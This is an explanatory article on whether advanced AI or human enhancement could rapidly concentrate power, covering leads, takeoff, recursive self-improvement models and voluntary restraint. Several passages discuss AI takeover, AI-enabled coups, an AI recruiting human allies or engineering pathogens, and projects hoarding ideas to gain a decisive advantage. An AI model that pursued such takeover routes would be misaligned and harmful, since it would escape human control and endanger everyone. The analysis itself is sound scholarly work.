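# Rapid power concentration through human enhancement or advanced AI, and voluntary restraint in developing them

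## What do rapid power concentration and voluntary restraint mean?

Rapid power concentration is a large and sudden shift of control over economic, military or political outcomes to one person, group, state or artificial intelligence (AI) system. Coups and conquests have caused such shifts before. The newer worry is that some people or a machine could become much more intelligent than everyone else within a short time, and might use that advantage to take control and keep it. This could in principle happen through advanced AI or through human enhancement, which would raise people's abilities, for example by choosing among embryos or connecting brains to computers. Voluntary restraint is one proposed response, in which the developers of a technology limit their own research, training or release even though no law requires it.

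### Leads, takeoffs and enhancement

A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, so the American lead in 1945 was about four years. A lead does not necessarily give the leader power over anyone. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage for an advantage in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the rest of the world. How large it must be depends on the competition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, notes that a technology good enough for world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

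Clear historical cases are hard to find. Contributors to KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, discussed two. The first was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, which Cortés and Pizarro each began with a few hundred men and superior technology. Others objected that European diseases accounted for much of the Spanish success and that many discontented locals joined the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied years later that an AI could find human allies too, so the comparison still holds. The second case was the American atomic monopoly. One participant thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42,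 and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have struggled to.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, contrasts a swift "hard" takeoff with a slower, more incremental one that ends in relatively stable machines. He treats "hard takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms, which is common, but it helps to distinguish them. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, so that progress speeds up. For example, an AI might find a cheaper way to train its successor, which then finds an even cheaper way. A takeoff could also happen without this loop if companies kept buying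 more computer chips.

Human enhancement covers any technology that raises abilities above what a person would otherwise have. This includes things nobody finds alarming, such as iodized salt and probably coffee. Bostrom notes that adding iodine to table salt costs a few cents per person per year and prevents a lifelong loss of intelligence in places where the diet lacks it. Strong intelligence amplification, an increase of about 30 to 50 IQ points or more, is the kind of enhancement that might matter for power. With an increase of 30 to 50 points, a child would score 130 to 150 instead of 100, a gain of two to more than three standard deviations (the usual unit of spread, 15 points on IQ scales).

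### From Good to Bostrom

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) described how machine intelligence could be used to improve itself. He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He thought science would then develop explosively, far faster than any science ever had, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

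In the same short essay, Good also considered human enhancement. If machine intelligence reached a limit, he thought the main hope of an explosion would lie in "specially bred men and women", who might then find a way for machines to get past it. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The definition does not fix how long each round of design takes, which would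 determine how fast the explosion happened. Good called the machine the last invention that humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between humans and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought intelligence amplification, his term chiefly for the networks and the human–computer links, might well be much easier to achieve than AI, since in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. He also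 wrote that amplification had already begun, largely unnoticed, and that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than building AI, but by the end of the paper he had given up that hope. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought a mind built from nothing might be more benign. He also doubted that bans would work, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast could still prove correct.

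Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the opposite view of restraint. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two respects. Their products could copy themselves, and a small group could misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He rejected technological shields because, in his view, they would be about as dangerous as the things they guarded against. He saw "relinquishment" as the remaining option, which meant limiting the development of overly dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

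Joy's example was the American decision to give up developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. By his account, the reasoning was that these weapons take enormous effort to invent but little to copy, so a country that pioneers them arms its own enemies. An international convention followed in 1972. Joy admitted that his three technologies would be harder to give up, because companies develop them for profit and they do not divide neatly into civilian and military uses. It is harder to verify that anyone has stopped when forbidden work is hard to tell from legitimate work. Critics replied within weeks. One reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), dismissed his thoughts about relinquishment as unrealistic and complained that he had ignored earlier writing on the subject.

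A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined activity for a set time or until stated conditions hold. It is a narrower form of restraint than Joy's kind of limit, which can be open-ended.

Bostrom's book put the routes in order. He distinguishes five:

- Artificial intelligence. Programmers build a "seed" system that improves its own design, at first by trial and error and with their help, later because it understands its own workings.
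- Whole brain emulation, a software copy of a particular brain. Technicians would slice and scan a preserved brain, reconstruct its network of neurons with image-processing software, and run the result on a computer. This needs no theory of how thinking works, but it needs a lot of microscopy. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, all 302 neurons of it, since the mid-1980s, and when Bostrom wrote they still lacked the connection strengths they would need to emulate it.
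- Biological enhancement, from better nutrition and drugs to genetic selection. Bostrom finds it implausible that any chemical could make a healthy adult dramatically more intelligent. He expects more from choosing among embryos, which requires only data on which genetic variants go with a trait, with no understanding of how they act.
- Brain–computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or do both.
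- Networks and organisations that let many people and machines think better together.

The most useful division for questions about power is between software and people. An owner can copy software, edit it and give it more memory, and for reasons like these Bostrom expects machines to eventually have enormous advantages over brains. An enhanced person has only one body and, if the enhancement is genetic, must first grow up.

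Bostrom also gave the literature its term for the most extreme concentration of power, "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could become a singleton by using that lead to stop others from catching up, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so might a democratic world republic. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could end arms races that separate states cannot, and that one formed in advance could share out benefits that a lone winner would otherwise seize. He also warns that a bad singleton would lack the usual checks on a bad state, whose people can emigrate and whose rivals can overtake it.

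### Who would hold the power

These writers had different holders of power in mind, often within the same text. One was Vinge's elite of augmented people. Joy worried about such people too, because he thought that if people re-engineered themselves into several unequal species, they would undermine the equality on which democracy rests.

Power could also concentrate in a group that controls AI but remains unaugmented. Joy found this possibility in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and was uncomfortable to see merit in it. Kaczynski argued that if humans keep control of machines that do all the work, "a tiny elite" will control the large systems and no longer need anyone else's labour. This concentration could happen suddenly through an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately using AI in place of human supporters.

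Or the AI itself might hold the power and act on its own goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from AI takeover. Making AI obedient would remove the danger of AI takeover but not of human takeover. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that who is in charge matters less than how much power a system gives its user or itself. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous harm if a dictator or a doomsday cult controlled it. He applies the same reasoning to brain–computer interfaces and intelligence augmentation, which might help people against a rogue AI but might also create new risks of misuse.

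Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, which could count as either an augmented person or an AI. Much of what Joy and Nielsen fear is a different problem, the spread of destructive power to many small groups. Concentrated control, which other people want to prevent, might be a remedy for that problem.

### Three kinds of speed

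"Rapid" is also ambiguous. It can describe research, deployment (getting a technology into use) or the gaining of power, and these can happen at very different speeds. The first nuclear test came six to seven years after the discovery of fission, and the United States used two atomic bombs within a month of that test. But it did not come to dominate the world in the four years when it alone had the bomb. With embryo selection, a clinic could adopt a new genetic test soon after its discovery, but it would take about two decades for the children to become adults who run companies or ministries.

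MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research so much that a century of technological progress fits into a decade. They expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, which depends on slow experiments, and they expect human deliberation to hardly speed up at all. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. In a variant, the century's technology advances at its real pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If they are right, a group might gain power quickly partly because the institutions that would normally check it still work at their old pace.

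### The argument for holding back

Together, these ideas form an argument that developers should hold back because someone can raise intelligence quickly, in people or in software, and whoever does so first gains decisive power over everyone else.

Each step can fail even if the others hold, and the steps might hold for AI but fail for enhancement, or the reverse. Whether intelligence can rise quickly is a question about technology, including what limits research, what it costs, and how long children take to grow up. The claim about decisive power depends on whether rivals are months or decades behind. Intelligence could rise very fast in ten places at once without putting anyone in charge. The two claims are somewhat connected, since the size of the jump in intelligence affects how far behind rivals are. In Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that very fast changes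 could well produce a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but that without such changes he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Besides the two claims before it, the conclusion needs a judgement that the resulting concentration of power would be bad, and a reason to think that those who hold back would prevent the concentration, not just change who benefits. Bostrom's mixed verdict on singletons leaves the first point open. Good, who expected the explosion, opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. Vinge also expected the explosion, and thought that anyone who abstained would lose the race. Joy thought people could abstain together if they found a way to check on one another.

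## When does a technological lead become decisive?

A lead in time matters because the leader keeps improving while everyone else catches up. If everyone's capability doubles every T months and the leader is L months ahead, a follower's capability must double L/T times to reach the leader's present level, so the leader is now 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower. With a six-month lead, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every twelve months, and 4 times as capable if it doubles every three.

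| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

Capability here must mean something we can meaningfully multiply, such as the amount of research a project completes in a month. How short T could become depends mostly on how much AI speeds up its own development.

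Rivals can also combine. If their capabilities add up, the leader outweighs eight equal rivals only if its lead is longer than three doubling times, since three doublings multiply capability by eight. The lead must therefore exceed three years if capability doubles every year, or nine months if it doubles every three months. Adding capabilities probably overstates the rivals' combined strength, because eight separate teams would duplicate a lot of each other's work.

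A team would need a much larger lead to outcompete the whole world. In a guest post for Katja Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to do so. That takes a little over 13 doublings, so the lead would have to be about 13 years at T = 12 and about 40 months at T = 3. Christiano thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. He added that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

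### What shortens a lead

Followers can often shorten L without repeating the leader's research. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several examples. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, included a graph of performance against computing power, and the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Rivals can also buy access to a model and train on its outputs, or buy a chip or robot and take it apart.

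Theft also helps followers, but they still have to build the technology. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, as Kokotajlo (2019) notes in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, and the American lead still lasted four years. With software the delay might be shorter. One member of the reading group doubted Bostrom's claim that a rival who could closely monitor the leading project would still take months to change approach, and asked why a rival with the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might not suit its computers.

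Trade shortens technological leads because the groups that hold them want the money from sales. Christiano pointed out that a small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it, since a technology is more useful when it is widely deployed. A group that refuses to sell keeps its secrets but has less to spend on research.

### How long leads are today

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reported that the best open models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In October 2025 Epoch AI had measured a lag of three months and about 7 points. The lag depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven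 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. The newsletter Interconnects puts the gap on the same index at roughly three to seven months since the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, but notes that the index tests models in simple standard set-ups, not in the coding tools that developers trained them to use.

The leading AI companies are close in capability. By the release dates and scores in Epoch's May table, OpenAI's GPT-5 was the top released model for 103 days from August 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then led for 23 days. OpenAI retook first place with GPT-5.2 and held it for ten weeks, then lost it to Gemini 3.1 Pro for two weeks before regaining it in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro. Even these short leads are partly noise. GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, and Epoch's uncertainty range for each model is about ten points wide.

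A four-month lead gives a ratio of 1.3 if capability doubles yearly and 2.5 if it doubles every three months, so in either case the leader would be less capable than eight followers combined. Index points do not convert into multiples of capability, so the measurements give the lead, L, but not the doubling time, T. They also cover only released models. A company that kept its best system for internal use would have a longer lead than the table shows, and one that wanted to turn its lead into power would have good reason to do so.

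### The AI-Foom debate

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone has the same doubling time. Whether that would be true of advanced AI was the main issue in a blog debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very fast. Yudkowsky thought growth could be local, meaning that one project might improve much faster than the world around it. Hanson expected improvements to spread. If one project doubles its capability every three months while everyone else takes a year, its capability relative to each of theirs grows eightfold every year, even if it starts with no lead.

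Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson compared this plan with a real attempt by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart saw all this long before most people did, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights besides the few key ones, and that these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

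Hanson also listed conditions that widen the winner's lead in a technological race, including unequal resources, earlier wins that make later wins easier, and designs in which a few crucial choices matter more than many small ones. The lead shrinks when information leaks or competitors share standards. It also shrinks when competitors need inputs from one another, because the winner's gains then also go to the rivals who supply it. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than some earlier innovations, mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

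Yudkowsky accepted the list and added what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the advantage from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools made his engineers somewhat more productive but did not redesign the engineers. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs should have a greater cumulative advantage than human tool teams.

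KatjaGrace reports that Hanson frames the dispute as one about whether there are "architectural" innovations still to be made, which she took to mean innovations with a large effect. He could cite his nine years as an AI researcher, in which he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. The short leads since 2025 fit his expectations better than Yudkowsky's, but they are weak evidence about a project in which AI does nearly all the research, because nobody has yet observed one.

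### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

Hanson's side of the debate argues that a single project could take over the world only by out-innovating the rest of the world combined. On this view, no project comes close to that before takeoff begins, and none will afterwards if everyone's research speeds up together.

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay tried to answer this question while accepting his opponents' picture of the future, which Christiano had described as the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance that a single AI project or AI would become able to take over such a world at 30% or more. He started from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He reasoned that if a 30-year lead was decisive then,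 a 3-year lead would be enough if change were 10 times faster, and a 0.3-year lead if it were 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo then used a toy model to show how a project might get that far ahead. Each project discovers ideas, decides whether to publish or hoard them, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard can therefore use more ideas than any other project. It works slightly faster as a result, so its hoard grows faster, even though the other projects together discover far more ideas. Kokotajlo thought hoarding was feasible because leaks and spying would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with the technology, and because investors already let AI companies lose money for years. He noted that England had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he attributed this to a whole economy being much leakier than one company.

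In his illustration, spying, leaks and sales narrow the leader's one-year lead to six months, which he mistakenly equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His own multipliers give 5 to 50 years, so only the upper part of that range reaches the 30 years he relies on. The 30-year figure also comes from comparisons between great powers, which were already a sizeable fraction of the world. A company starts out far smaller and would presumably need a longer lead.

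Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake, which he says none of his commenters had caught. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he writes that he had confused leads measured in hoarded ideas with leads measured in clock time. In his model, the leader's surplus of ideas grows, but his historical argument depends on a lead of a certain number of years, which shrinks automatically when everyone innovates faster.

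Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If research speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 300 ideas a year, the same 90 ideas give a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 900 to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo compares two identical cars accelerating one after the other onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at full speed. That is the best case for the leader, in which every project keeps its discoveries secret and relies only on its own. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which helps both projects equally, its lead in time shrinks dramatically. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty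 years during the twentieth century.

Faster progress does little for the leader if everyone shares it, because it shortens both the lead, L, and the doubling time, T, in the formula 2^(L/T). Suppose each doubling of capability takes 30 new ideas and the leader is 90 ideas ahead. If L is 36 months and T is 12, the leader is eight times as capable as its rival. If ideas then come ten times as fast for everyone, L falls to 3.6 months and T to 1.2, and the ratio is still eight. Holding L at 36 months while T falls would repeat the earlier mistake and give a ratio of about a billion. The leader would benefit from faster progress inside its own project, which brings the question back to Yudkowsky and Hanson.

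Kokotajlo called his original argument wrong but did not entirely abandon its conclusion. He still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a fast enough world, and that leads of that length are fairly common. He also thinks a corporation would probably have a decisive lead if 30% of the strategically relevant research happened inside it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. One commenter suggested that leaks depend on social habits and might not speed up as much as research does, which would make hoarding easier than in the past. Kokotajlo agreed this would be a factor but was unsure whether it could overcome the automatic shrinking of leads.

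### From capability to power

Even a large advantage in capability does not translate directly into power. KatjaGrace notes that an AI could do more valuable work than all of humanity and still dominate nobody if different people control different copies of it, as is the case with most technologies.

A unified project would also need new weapons and machines. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) argues that these take experiments and prototypes, which can go no faster than the chemistry and biology involved, and then factories, energy, raw materials and permits. It adds that better technology speeds up construction only after it has itself been built with the old technology. In the comments, Denkenberger replied that self-replicating nanotechnology could start from a tiny sample sent by post and, doubling every 100 seconds, produce a million intercontinental missiles in about two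 hours. Another reader pointed out that uranium is so dilute in seawater that each warhead would require cubic kilometres of water. Denkenberger then suggested engineered viruses instead, which need much less material. The claim that physical production takes years is therefore stronger for factories and armies than for weapons that copy themselves.

Rivals can also respond. Christiano thought a government was more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start seizing other people's. Allies can pool their forces, and a country with nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike can deter an opponent many times richer. A lead over such a country is decisive only if it provides a way to disarm the country, defend against its weapons, or gain control of its government from inside. Kokotajlo imagines a corporation doing the last of these in the United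 States, through technologically enhanced lobbying and activism rather than war.

The conquests of Cortés and Pizarro are the usual evidence that a small force can beat these odds. Technology was only part of why they succeeded. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, the year before it fell, and thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs fought beside the Spaniards. Both conquerors also captured the ruler they faced. The local allies do little to weaken the comparison with AI, since an AI could find human allies too. One participant in the reading group noted that the allies wrongly expected to keep a privileged position afterwards, and people could make that mistake again. Disease is a stronger objection, because the Spaniards brought smallpox by accident, while an AI would need to make a pathogen on purpose.

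The bigger problem is the size of the lead. The Aztecs and Incas had no ally with ships, steel and guns. When several countries had similar technology, they held each other back. Kokotajlo himself writes that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had let it. The conquests are reasonable evidence about what happens to people who are far behind everyone else, but they provide little evidence about a project four months ahead of its nearest competitor.

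### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country's lead might become decisive without conquest if its economy grew to be nearly all of the world economy. Forethought's essay examines this possibility, setting aside whether other countries would intervene militarily. It assumes that AI comes to automate both mental and physical work, so that output can buy more labour, which produces more output. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising. The essay acknowledges that most economists expect no large acceleration.

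Its simplest model has no trade and no copying between countries. Output follows Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant, so a bigger economy grows at a faster rate. With k = 0.01, an economy that starts at 2 reaches 10 after 40 years, and one that starts at 1 reaches only 1.7. The first was twice as large and is now six times as large. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates it would have stayed twice as large. (The formula gives infinite output for the larger economy in year 50, so it can describe only the period before physical limits slow growth down.)

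The United States produces about 25% of world output, but the countries that produce the other 75% would outgrow it if they traded freely among themselves. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would hurt any country, because none makes everything it needs, especially chips. But if a break in trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

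Forethought finds the most convincing objection to be that other countries could copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would earn the most by working with foreign factories, workers and raw materials, so most of the new robots would be abroad, where other countries could study them. To prevent this, the government would have to block profitable sales on a large scale, making its own citizens poorer in the meantime. Forethought thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their existing controls on AI chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized the government might also block the sales. Members of a bloc might hesitate because they could be left behind later. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology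 could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could forbid such a split.

A country might make a temporary technological lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. A country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead would keep its share after others had caught up in technology. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the solar system.

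The essay also calculates what a single company would need to outgrow the world, an outcome it considers unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else, who Forethought estimates have about $400 trillion. Starting from $1 trillion, that takes nine doublings, so a company whose monopoly lasted nine months would have to double its capital every month. Forethought had estimated that capital would double in about a year just after AI can do all human work, so the monopoly would have to last almost nine years. It later added that the estimate should instead start from the AI available after a burst of software self-improvement, which makes faster doubling, and therefore a company's success, more plausible. The company would also have to keep its own government from intervening while it grew.

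## How fast could AI improve once it does AI research?

The shortest doubling times in the previous section assume that AI does most AI research. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of an AI that can do everything its human researchers do. The copies look for better algorithms for training and running models. If they find a way to run the same model on half as many chips, the company can run 20,000 copies on the chips it already has. If they find a better way to train models, the next model is also a better researcher. The larger and better workforce then looks for more improvements.

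*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes this software loop from two slower ones, in which AI designs better chips or builds more of them. Software could improve fastest because a new algorithm doesn't require a new factory. The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, notes that some people use this term for any feedback from AI into its own development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth speed up or for fully autonomous growth (METR, 2026). AI already contributes to its own development, but we don't know how strong this feedback can become.

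### A growth model

Economists describe the loop with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 for innovation in general:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, and doubling it halves the computing power needed for the same result. R is research effort, and the exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress per month. With a smaller λ, they make less than twice as much because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. With β = 0, a fixed team could keep software growing at the same percentage rate forever.

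While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to A, because doubling A doubles the number of AI copies the chips can run. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

Take λ = 1 and β = 0.8. The growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, with every doubling of A, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. With β = 1.25, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the total times are:

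| Doublings | Software level | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 32× | 23 months | 30 months | 44 months |
| 10 | about 1,000× | 35 months | 5 years | 12 years |
| 20 | about 1,000,000× | 43 months | 10 years | 82 years |

With β = 0.8, the formula reaches infinity after 46 months, so some limit has to stop the acceleration before then. The first few doublings look fairly similar in all three columns, so someone who had only noisy measurements of them would struggle to tell an explosion from a slowdown.

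The explosion that Good predicted is therefore not guaranteed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even if machines did all the research, the difficulty of making further improvements could grow faster than the machines' abilities.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a model of this kind to estimate how fast AI would improve once it can do all AI research. They give about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of progress at the recent pace into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

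Their answer rests on three guesses. The first is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research, which they put at 2 to 32 times. The second is the ratio λ/β, which they put at 0.4 to 3.6, a range that includes both the explosion and the slowdown in the table (ratios of 1.25 and 0.8). The third is how far software can improve before it hits a limit, which they put at 6 to 16 factors of ten, based partly on asking people how much more efficient than the brain software could become. In a later comment, a co-author agreed that this limit is much more uncertain than their simulations assume, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

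### What could slow the loop

AI systems doing research would need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly go into a product. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting to test their ideas, unless they could learn much more from each experiment.

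Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, the two are substitutes, so a large number of AI researchers could make up for scarce chips. In the other, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest models, each is of little use without the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

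Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. There is evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones. But researchers may have looked for such algorithms because their companies kept buying more chips, and an AI workforce with a fixed supply of chips might look for other kinds.

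In practice, the supply of computing power isn't fixed. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Revenue from better AI also pays for more chips, so the software loop is part of a larger and slower economic loop. If chips run short, that loop could relieve the shortage, but only as fast as investment and construction allow.

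Research tasks that only people can do would also limit the speed. If AI made 80% of the work instantaneous and people did the other 20% at their old pace, research would go only five times as fast. The most commonly suggested example of such a task is judging which ideas are worth pursuing, which researchers call taste. The limit would disappear if AI learned to do these tasks too.

AI might help with only some parts of training. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", each of which would look like the start of an intelligence explosion until it ended. If a training run uses half its computing power on each of two processes and AI can improve only one, the total computing power needed can at best halve. Some components also can improve only so far. Low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

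*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but that doesn't show much about how it will do higher up. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and each 1% gain had taken people about 16 hours of work. That comes to roughly 5,600 hours, or about three working years for one person, and most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found most of the easy gains, but a self-improving AI would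 soon have few easy gains left too.

A successful loop could make AI better at AI research, where a computer can often check the results, without making it much better at anything else. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that getting good at solving problems requires a source of those problems, and that for general ability the only source is slow, expensive contact with the real world. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI research will probably accelerate before broader abilities do. They add that an AI built to do well on benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, and broader abilities could then follow quickly.

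### What AI can do in research

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it from a set of mostly software tasks, measuring each task's length by how long skilled people take. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives horizons of about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that a lot of AI research consists of jobs that take a person a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, so these jobs now fall within models' time horizons.

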